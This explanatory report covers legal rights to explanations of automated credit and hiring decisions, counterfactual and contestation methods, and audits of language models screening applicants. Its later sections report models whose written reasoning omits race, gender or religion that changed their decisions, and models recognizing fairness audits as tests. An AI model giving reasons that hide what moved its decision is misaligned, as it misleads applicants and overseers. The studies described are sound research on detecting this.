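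A bank that chooses the chart explaining its model also chooses part of the evidence others will use to judge it. The bank could pick a design that makes bias less noticeable, calculate SHAP scores in the way that gives sex the smaller role, or mention race only when it reversed a decision. It could do all of this without saying anything false about the model, so checking the chart's faithfulness might not expose these choices.

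How often organizations do this is unknown, and chart design had only a small effect in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. But a bank could choose the chart that best concealed the bias without intending to deceive anyone, by testing several on customers and keeping the one that earned the most trust.

A regulator or auditor could reduce this risk by choosing the format and the method of calculation before seeing the results. They could also test a proposed chart as Kaufman and colleagues did, by showing people versions of it for a fair model and for a biased one. A good chart should make the biased model look worse. Customer satisfaction would be a poor test, since people may be happiest with a chart that hides the problem.

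The bank could also release the scores, so that an applicant's adviser could draw a different chart, and publish approval rates for each group. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that such figures help people recognize bias through a proxy. But the participants in that study could only accept or reject one applicant at a time, and recognizing the bias did not make their decisions fairer than if they had seen no explanation. A loan officer who notices that the model penalizes women's colleges needs a way to get it corrected, as the doctors had with the asthma term.

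## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A company that turns someone down has little reason to reveal how its model reached the decision, so people often depend on the law to get an explanation. For years, European lawyers disagreed about whether the law entitled people to one. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract worth ten euros a month.

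### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the regulation allows such a decision, Article 22 lets the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. The preamble helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no rights.

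Goodman and Flaxman thought that these provisions amounted to a right to an explanation, but the 2017 paper that proposed counterfactuals denied it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only how much each factor counted across all its decisions. An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, thought, however, that people should also get the reasons for their own result. The difference matters to an applicant because income may carry half the weight in a model overall even though her credit history decided her case. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, still describes the right as controversial.

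A second problem arose when one company calculated a score and another used it. The credit agency could argue that it had only supplied a number, and the bank could not explain how the agency had calculated it. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The agency must therefore give the person the information.

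### The ten-euro contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because of a poor credit rating. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had calculated the rating automatically. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by neither giving CK meaningful information about the logic involved nor properly explaining why it could not. That decision was final, but the Vienna court enforcing it was unsure what the agency had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice.

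The Vienna court itself had favoured a long list. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, sets it out:

- the data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- the scores that the same rule gave other people in the six months before and after CK's.

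With all this, CK could have recalculated the score and compared it with other people's.

The Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

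Trade secrets do not excuse a company from answering. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The Court also rejected national rules that generally deny access when a trade secret is at stake. In Eric Loomis's case in Wisconsin, by contrast, the formula behind his score was kept secret even from the judges.

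The ruling is a clear improvement for people who could not have understood a formula. But a person who gets only a summary must trust the company that wrote it, because checking the score requires the formula and the values. CDBF takes the ruling to mean that companies need not reveal the whole algorithm, but this does not rule out a court ordering them to.

### The law in December 2026

The GDPR right covers many kinds of decision, but only when they are fully automated. Even after the SCHUFA ruling, a company can try to avoid giving an explanation by having an employee consider each case. Two newer EU laws apply even when a person makes the final decision.

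One is the new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask for a review. Górski points out that "logic" is still vague. It could cover anything from a notice that the lender used AI to a full set of equations. The directive would not have helped CK, because it doesn't treat an ongoing service paid for in instalments as credit.

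The other is Article 86 of the AI Act. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the systems the act lists as high-risk, in fields such as employment and education. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are also high-risk.

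The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it postpones sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter to 2 December 2027 for the listed systems. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so the postponement does not appear to cover it. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed sections. The right may therefore apply from August 2026 without anyone being able to rely on it with confidence until December 2027.

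Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 86 will apply to credit. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) give credit scoring as an example of a high-risk system and say that companies using such systems must provide explanations under Article 86. Górski thinks the article does not cover credit scoring, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the right to an explanation, and the Consumer Credit Directive does. His reading fits the text well for ordinary loans. If he is right, Article 86 would matter most for decisions about jobs and education in which a person acts on a model's advice.

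In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has for decades entitled refused applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. Under the regulation that implements it, "you failed to reach the qualifying score" is not specific enough. The lender must name the main factors it relied on but need not say how or why they counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued circulars stating that this duty still applied when a lender's algorithm was too complex to explain. It withdrew them in May 2025. The act and the regulation did not change, so lenders still owe specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to find them in a complex model.

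### How to calculate a counterfactual explanation

A US notice names factors, while the Court of Justice suggested telling people what difference a change would have made. That is close to the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their method searches for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce the desired prediction:

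x* = arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is an altered version, f is the model and y′ is the prediction the person needs. The first term penalizes altered data that miss the target. The second, d, penalizes altered data that are far from the real ones. The weight λ sets the balance between them, and in practice the algorithm keeps raising λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. The distance is

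d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes changes in income and debt comparable.

Suppose the woman who was refused a loan earns €30,000 a year and owes €5,000, and the model estimates her chance of repaying from these two numbers, in thousands of euros:

f = 0.20 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt

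This gives 0.40, and the bank requires 0.50. Let the MAD be 8 for income and 2 for debt. She would reach 0.50 by earning €10,000 more, a distance of 10/8 = 1.25, or by clearing her debt, a distance of 5/2 = 2.5. The search therefore changes only her income.

| λ | Income in the altered data | Predicted chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €33,750 | 43.8% |
| 1,000 | €39,375 | 49.4% |
| 10,000 | €39,938 | 49.9% |

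As λ grows, the answer approaches €40,000, and the bank can tell her that she would have received the loan with that income.

The answer depends on how the bank measures distance. If it calculated the MAD from borrowers whose debts varied more, and got 5 instead of 2, clearing her debt would count as a distance of only 1. The bank would then tell her that she would have received the loan if she had owed nothing. Both statements are true of the same model, so a bank can choose one to avoid discussing the other.

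Even without any such motive, the same person may get different explanations. Sovrano and colleagues rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties relevant to the AI Act. DiCE, a widely used program for finding counterfactuals, got a 5 for naming only features that affect the prediction, but a 1 for stability, partly because its search starts from a random point. LIME got a 2 and a 1 on the same two properties. These ratings are rough comparisons, because they are the researchers' judgements of earlier studies, revised from a first draft by ChatGPT.

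### Changing the outcome or challenging it

A statement such as "you would have received the loan with an income of €40,000" gives the woman a target, but it is less clear that it helps her show that the bank was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish recourse, where she believes she would not have repaid and needs to change both that fact and the decision, from contestation, where she believes she would have repaid and only the decision needs to change.

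Freiesleben and colleagues judge the bank by its own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who they are, so it accepts some risk and lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold, τ. Let p(x) be the true share of people with data x who repay. The model only estimates this share, and the data it uses may contain mistakes, so the decision can go wrong in several ways. Freiesleben and colleagues arrange these in four levels, with the strongest grounds for a challenge at the top.

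| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Facts the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone although p(x) is above τ for her correct data | Mistakes in her data, or disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some data close to hers | Counterfactuals and Anchors |
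| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model makes a wrong estimate for some data close to hers, which may not affect any decision | LIME |

The two upper levels concern the applicant herself, but the two lower ones may concern only other people who resemble her, and almost every model makes a mistake about somebody.

### Why the usual explanations find only an error nearby

People often spot a suspicious decision by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a standard collection of German credit records. Their model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person for 1,382 marks. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, suggesting that asking for more money counted in the applicant's favor.

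This certainly looks like a mistake, although the example is extreme. The researchers let the model, a decision tree, grow without limit. It was right for 68% of applicants, while approving everyone would have been right for about 70%. They also picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual.

Even so, the explanation does not show that the refusal was the mistake. Suppose a bank lends to people with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but its model's estimate is double the true chance for everyone below 50%. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. A very similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The counterfactual shows that the model treats two similar people differently, but the mistake was lending to the second applicant.

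LIME can show even less. Suppose that once people's true chance of repaying is above 50%, the same model gives safer borrowers lower estimates. It might estimate 80% for someone whose true chance is 60%, and 70% for someone whose true chance is 65%. LIME would correctly report that a stronger application lowers the estimate. That relationship makes no sense, but the bank is still right to lend to both people.

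The rules that Anchors produces have a similar weakness. In the German data, a simpler model refused everyone who had little in their current account and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. A loan officer might believe that people with substantial savings should get such loans. Ten past applicants fitted both rules, which lead to opposite decisions. If the loan officer is right, the model is wrong about someone who fits both rules, but that may not be the person complaining.

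All of this assumes that common sense is correct, which it sometimes isn't. For example, a bank has a good legal reason to treat two applicants differently if they are identical except that one is 17 and the other 18.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove these limits mathematically for the three methods and the intuitions they paired with them. They expect, but have not proved, that the same holds for other explanations. The proofs also concern what an explanation can establish by itself. If an applicant learns that she would have got the loan by asking for 38 marks more, she may not have proved anything, but a reasonable bank would look at her case again.

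### Evidence that could reverse the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards.

**Mistakes in the data.** The bank may have out-of-date information about her job, or the court record of somebody with the same name. If the model accepts her once the record is correct, the bank can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling applicants what data the bank used and letting them try other values. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has wrongly recorded her debts as too high a share of her income. A counterfactual would expose the mistake if it gave a limit that she knew she already met. But the bank might send her one about something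 else, so showing her the record would be simpler and more reliable.

**Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 accept her. If refusing her is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if accepting her is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her:

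θ = min(share that accept, share that refuse)

This calculation requires correct data about her and no good reason to prefer the bank's own model to the others.

A value of 30% is a strong reason to review the case but seems a weak reason to reverse the refusal, since most of the models agree with it. Disagreement between models reveals arbitrary decisions better than it reveals biased data, because all 100 models learned from the same records. If those records understate how reliably immigrants repay, the models could unanimously refuse a good borrower.

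A refused applicant might show the bank facts its model did not consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, just as a student accused of cheating can show her professor earlier drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more information makes no more mistakes on average than an ideal model with less, which supports taking the contract into account. But the bank has no model that includes the contract, so the applicant must argue for how much it should count, and the bank may disagree.

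They suggest that the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all of this. The right to express a view could include submitting new facts. Under Recital 71, companies should correct inaccurate data and minimize the risk of errors, which could support a right to know how far equally good models disagree. Such a right would go well beyond the ruling on CK's contract, which concerned what data the agency used and how. It would also cost more, because the bank would have to train many models and answer every new submission. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a company that cannot support a real challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

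### Counterfactuals that change a forbidden feature

Freiesleben and colleagues consider only whether a decision is correct by the bank's standards, not whether it is wrong because it discriminates. A counterfactual can be much more powerful in cases of discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough for someone to demand that an employer revoke a decision.

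They also require weaker evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues do. The evidence need only show a serious possibility of error to start a review, and the reviewers then decide whether to reverse the decision. By that standard, the applicant who could have borrowed 1,382 marks probably has grounds for a review too.

Sometimes a person needs the counterfactual to challenge a decision, but it is not sufficient. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers rejected him after a personality test. To challenge the rejections, he would need to know the counterfactual, that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also need to show that he scored badly because of his condition and that the condition did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs that could support the last point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual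 might not.

The standard method for choosing counterfactuals is poorly suited to this purpose. It selects the smallest change, and programs designed for recourse leave out anything a person can't change, including race and sex. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The extra year may be the smaller change, but Kenji should be able to use the counterfactual about race. An employer that could choose which one to send him would have an obvious reason to mention only his experience.

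Checking the forbidden features also requires testing them in combination. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. For n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 3 for two features and 31 for five. Even a complete set of tests would miss discrimination through a proxy.

Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put their own questions to the model. Behm could ask about the personality test, and Kenji about race. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who asked enough might reconstruct the model or learn private information about others. People may also not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote recommend help from case workers who know the model and have seen earlier challenges.

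Their medical example shows how this could help. A model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so this reason does not apply to him. The counterfactual lets him or a case worker identify the fact the model has missed, though it does not prove the prediction wrong. Explanations can therefore be used alongside the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues prefer.

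Huang and Grote leave open how much spending on case workers the right to an explanation justifies. An employer that rejects thousands of applicants could not easily give each of them an adviser, though probably only a minority would ask for one.

### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

Górski thinks the law should require a justification instead of a technical explanation. A technical explanation describes how a model arrived at a result, while a justification gives reasons why the result is right. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired during the trial. A judge who relied on an expert can't just say that the expert decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should have to meet the same standard.

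He regards technical explanations given to consumers as a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies without telling people anything they can use. Part of his evidence comes from his own studies, in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the highlighted passages and other output of explanation methods. If lawyers struggle with these, most consumers probably will too. The EU's data protection authorities already ask for some justification in their guidelines, under which a company should say what categories of data it uses and why they are relevant. Doshi-Velez and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2017, when they recommended holding AI systems to the standard of explanation that currently applies to people.

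Górski is right that CK cannot learn from a list of weights why a credit agency should be allowed to count a particular fact. A justification would at least give CK an argument to answer. But a company can write a good justification for almost any decision. Suppose CK's address had lowered the score, and the agency defended the result by pointing to a late payment. The argument might be sensible, but CK would never learn that the address had mattered. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft these justifications from the details of a case and the output of technical methods, with a layer of logical rules to support them. He admits that such models can present false information as fact, and false information could be harder to notice in a fluent justification.

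Different laws may also need different kinds of explanation. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derive separate requirements from company directors' duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. An explanation that satisfies a consumer might be useless to an engineer looking for a defect, and the reverse is at least as likely.

The ruling on CK's contract limits how far a justification can replace an explanation of an automated decision about a person. The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a respectable reason that played no part in the score would not be enough. To check whether a reason played a part, a court or data protection authority would still need a faithful technical account of the model.

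## Language models that screen résumés and do not state what moved them

A language model can give reasons without a separate explanation method. If an employer asks it whether to interview an applicant, it can write a paragraph about her experience and skills before answering yes or no. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It resembles the justification that Górski wants companies to give, and an employer could forward it to the applicant. But the model generates its reasoning like any other text, by predicting one word after another, and this process does not ensure that the reasoning includes everything that affected the decision.

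Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning omits something that influenced its decision by changing one detail in a résumé, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the reasoning mentions the detail. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for race and gender in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Earlier studies had found that models treated résumés that differed only in race or gender almost equally when the prompt (the text an employer gives the model) included an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks suspected that those tests had been too simple.

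### Bias that came back with realistic details

The study used 111 real résumés from people in information technology and changed the names to suggest a black or white man or woman. The prompt asked the model to screen applicants and included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With nothing else in the prompt, the warnings worked, and the racial gap in interview rates was under two percentage points in all four of the open models, whose internals anyone can download.

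Karvonen and Marks then kept the warnings and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared. Adding details about Meta raised the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored black candidates over white ones and women over men.

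Gaps of similar size remained in the commercial models after Karvonen and Marks removed one possible cause by deleting every phrase that praised diversity from the careers page's description of Meta's culture. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers added the instruction about the top 10%. An employer therefore can't assume that a prompt that passed a fairness test will still be fair after a small edit.

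In another experiment, the résumés were anonymous but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Some named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. The open models favored candidates from the historically black colleges. Removing names from applications, a common precaution against discrimination, would not have prevented this. The colleges may also differ in prestige and other ways, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

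### Reasoning that never mentioned race or gender

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for words about race and gender wherever a commercial model had a statistically significant gap, and also had GPT-4o read the reasoning. Neither method found any case in which the reasoning mentioned race or gender as a factor.

They looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which was trained to reason at length before answering. In one setting, it chose black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing only the signal of race or gender reversed the decision, and there was no acknowledgement of this in the model's reasoning for any of them.

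The reasons could all have been true, because a borderline candidate has both strengths and weaknesses, and a model can write an accurate paragraph for either decision. A reader who sees only one paragraph has nothing to compare it with. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on difficult tasks, where a model has to work through the steps to reach an answer. A model can judge a résumé without working through steps and still give a plausible reason afterwards.

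### Correcting the internal representation

Neither warnings nor written reasoning solved the problem, so Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal representations. They used affine concept editing, which finds the direction in which the representations change with race or gender and moves every text's representation to the same neutral position along it. TCAV, the method for testing image classifiers, also finds a direction for a concept, but only measures the concept's effect.

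Suppose a layer represents a text with only two numbers, which vary equally from text to text.

1. **Find the group means.** Run the model on short invented scenarios about white and black people and average the representations for each group. Say the means are (8, 12) and (2, 4).
2. **Find the direction.** Subtract one mean from the other, which gives (6, 8), and scale the result to length 1. The direction, u, is (0.6, 0.8). In a real model some numbers vary much more than others, so the method first divides each difference by that number's standard deviation.
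3. **Find the midpoint.** A text's position along the direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The group means are at 14.4 and 4.4, so the midpoint, b, is 9.4.
4. **Shift each new text to the midpoint.** If v is the text's representation, the corrected version is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The table applies the last step to a résumé with two different names.

| | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name |
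|---|---|---|
| Original representation | (12, 9) | (6, 1) |
| Position along the direction | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| Distance from the midpoint | +5 | −5 |
| Change | (−3, −4) | (+3, +4) |
| Corrected representation | (9, 5) | (9, 5) |

The rest of the model now receives the same numbers whichever name is on the résumé. In a real model, a name also affects the representation in other directions, so some of the difference remains. Karvonen and Marks make this correction for race and gender in every layer and at every piece of the text.

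Setting the position to zero is simpler and would also make the two versions equal, but zero lies outside the range between the two group means, so the later layers would receive unusual values. In early trials, this damaged the Gemma-3 models so severely that they could no longer give valid answers.

The correction reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all. In settings without bias, the share of candidates a model accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks measured the loss of general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

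| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The loss is small for the first two models. The smallest model loses nearly four points, which is harder to dismiss, and an employer might do better to choose a different model.

The correction also reduced the gap between the colleges, although the scenarios used to find the direction had nothing to do with colleges. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and that the inference affected their decisions, though their written reasoning had not revealed this.

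The experiment is therefore one of the better arguments for looking inside a model, but it did more for fairness than for the individual applicant, who still has no reliable account of why a corrected model rejected her. Only someone with access to the model's internals can make the correction, so an employer that rents a commercial model would depend on the developer. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two racial groups and two genders, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description.

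### Searching for influences that nobody has listed

Karvonen and Marks tested attributes they had chosen in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for others. They call an influence on a decision an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions.

- Adding or removing the feature changes decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other.
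- Among the pairs of applications where the decision changed, the model's reasoning cites the feature as a justification in no more than 30%.

The second condition counts indirect references, and even a statement that the feature is not a factor. It doesn't count reasoning that merely repeats the feature while summarizing the application.

The search needs only the model's answers, not its internals.

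1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones. A language model reads three from each group and suggests features that might affect decisions. It does not see any of the decisions.
2. For each feature, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasizes the feature and one that removes it. Another check discards features whose two versions also differ in other ways. It eliminated 42% of the candidates.
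3. The program drops any feature that the tested model's reasoning already cites in more than 30% of ordinary cases.
4. The tested model decides on both versions of about 200 applications. If the result is still unclear, the program keeps doubling the sample until the applications run out, and gives up early on features that seem unlikely to matter.
5. The program reports the features that meet both conditions.

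Testing many features will produce some false alarms, just as checking many subgroups does for an auditor using FairVis. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of features. With 50 features, each would have to be significant at the 0.1% level.

They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The table shows how many of the seven had each unstated preference.

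| The model favored | Hiring (1,336 résumés) | Loans (2,500 applications) | Admissions (1,500 applications) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Minority religions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Proficient English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A formal tone | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Spanish ability | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The differences in acceptance rates ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. The preferences for women and minorities match what Karvonen and Marks found by hand, which suggests the search works. The preferences for language and tone were new, and an auditor who tested only legally protected attributes would have missed them.

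### One sentence about religion

Arcuschin and colleagues illustrate the method with two loan applications that Claude Sonnet 4 assessed. The applications were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, and Claude rejected one and approved the other. Both replies discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which was described as an insurmountable concern in the rejection but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

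Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. In the pairs where the decision changed, the reasoning mentioned religion 12.4% of the time. In the rest, roughly seven out of eight, a rejected applicant who read the reasoning would have thought the decision was purely about money. If she had then paid off some of her debt, she would have been acting on an incomplete explanation.

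The program that judged whether the reasoning cited a feature agreed with human readers on 84% of a sample. Most of its mistakes were finding a citation where people saw none, so it would miss real unstated influences more often than it reported false ones. To test the whole search, the researchers gave a model a preference in each of 40 cases and told it not to reveal the preference in its reasoning. The search detected 34 of these preferences. In another 40 cases the model stated its preference, and the search correctly excluded all of them.

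Setting such cases aside can be misleading. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of ordinary cases, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions it sometimes treated an applicant's background as an advantage, while in loans it called such details irrelevant. The search counts a denial as a citation, so it would drop a feature that Grok called irrelevant even if the feature still affected its decisions. Such a denial would arguably be worse than silence, because it would mislead readers about the feature's effect. The search found no unverbalized biases for Grok in admissions, but Arcuschin and colleagues say the underlying preferences were still there.

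The search also can't find a feature that the first language model never suggests, and it can miss reasoning that refers to a group only through a proxy, such as an activity more common among the group's members.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair, so a person must still decide which of the influences their search finds are unfair. A preference for Spanish speakers could be sensible for a job that involves Spanish-speaking customers. But the job in the experiment was in software engineering, the posting mentioned no languages, and a further test suggested that the preference was partly about ethnicity or culture. A preference for formal writing is harder to judge. It might disadvantage people with less education or a different first language, but the law generally doesn't forbid lenders from taking tone into account.

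### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of applicants

An outcome audit can detect a racial gap that does not appear in a model's written reasoning. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, based their audit on experiments in which economists sent invented applications to real employers. They took 6,006 entry-level job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. They then asked 14 models to answer yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

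The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose the white applicant but not the black one in 953 pairs, and the reverse in 443. The racial gap is the difference between these numbers divided by all 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 points. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use, shows whether such an imbalance could easily be due to chance. If b and c are the two counts,

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

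A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The 443 pairs give reason not to read too much into a single case. If names affected decisions in no consistent direction, about half the changes would go each way, so many of these changes may only reflect an unstable model. Huang and Grote thought that a counterfactual about race could be enough to challenge a rejection. But a black applicant whom a language model rejected, and would have chosen under a white-sounding name, might also have been chosen under another black-sounding name. She could still reasonably complain that the decision was arbitrary, but she would need results from many names to show racial discrimination.

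Later OpenAI models behaved differently.

| Model | Release | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favor of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favor of black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant gap |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favored black names, by as much as 3.01 points for a small Llama model from Meta, and four had no significant gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, and most later models favored women. Gao and colleagues argue that a preference in either direction is unfair.

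They suggest that developers' training after the initial training on text first overcorrected the old bias and then brought models closer to neutrality. This fits OpenAI's three models, but the audit did not test the cause, and only one model dates from 2023. The models also gave one-word answers to a short prompt with no description of company culture or demand for the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks found that adding those details created gaps in models that had looked fair, so GPT-5.4-mini, which showed no gap in the audit, may show one with a more realistic prompt.

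### When the design of the audit matters as much as race

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and the urgency of medical cases to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The applications differed only in the name. The models rated them from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four at a time.

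An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some groups when ranking them side by side. If this were generally true, an auditor could reach opposite conclusions about the same model by switching from rating to ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal. They planned 36 comparisons, including black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones in each task and format, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between black and white applicants was 0.2 points, and the margin of error rules out a gap much larger than half a point.

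There may still be a tiny preference for Black job applicants, who received ratings 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. Four of the five models rated them higher. Some of the ranking tests were also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the charity study.

The order in which candidates were listed affected the ranking at least as clearly as race did. The first candidate listed gained about a tenth of a place, roughly twice the largest demographic effect in the same test. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so they are better described as comparable. An employer that always listed applicants alphabetically would give some of them a small, unjustified advantage, and no explanation of their qualifications would reveal it.

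The usual test for discrimination in a ranking was almost useless when Vohra and Ravikiran tried it on language models. They submitted one application under four names, and the models ranked all four equally every time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties did not show special care about race. When asked what the request had been for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. To get useful rankings, the researchers had to mix applications of different quality and balance the names across them. Few models then said without being asked that the request was a test.

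Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a serious mistake in a side experiment with reworded instructions. Black applicants appeared to do 0.32 points worse, but the random selection had given black names weaker applications on average. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

These are the most reassuring results for recent models, but they come from short prompts and only 12 basic profiles per task, and the models' reasoning was switched off where the provider allowed it. Names were the only signal of race and gender. The study doesn't show how the same models would respond if given a careers page, a demand for the top 10% or a college affiliation.

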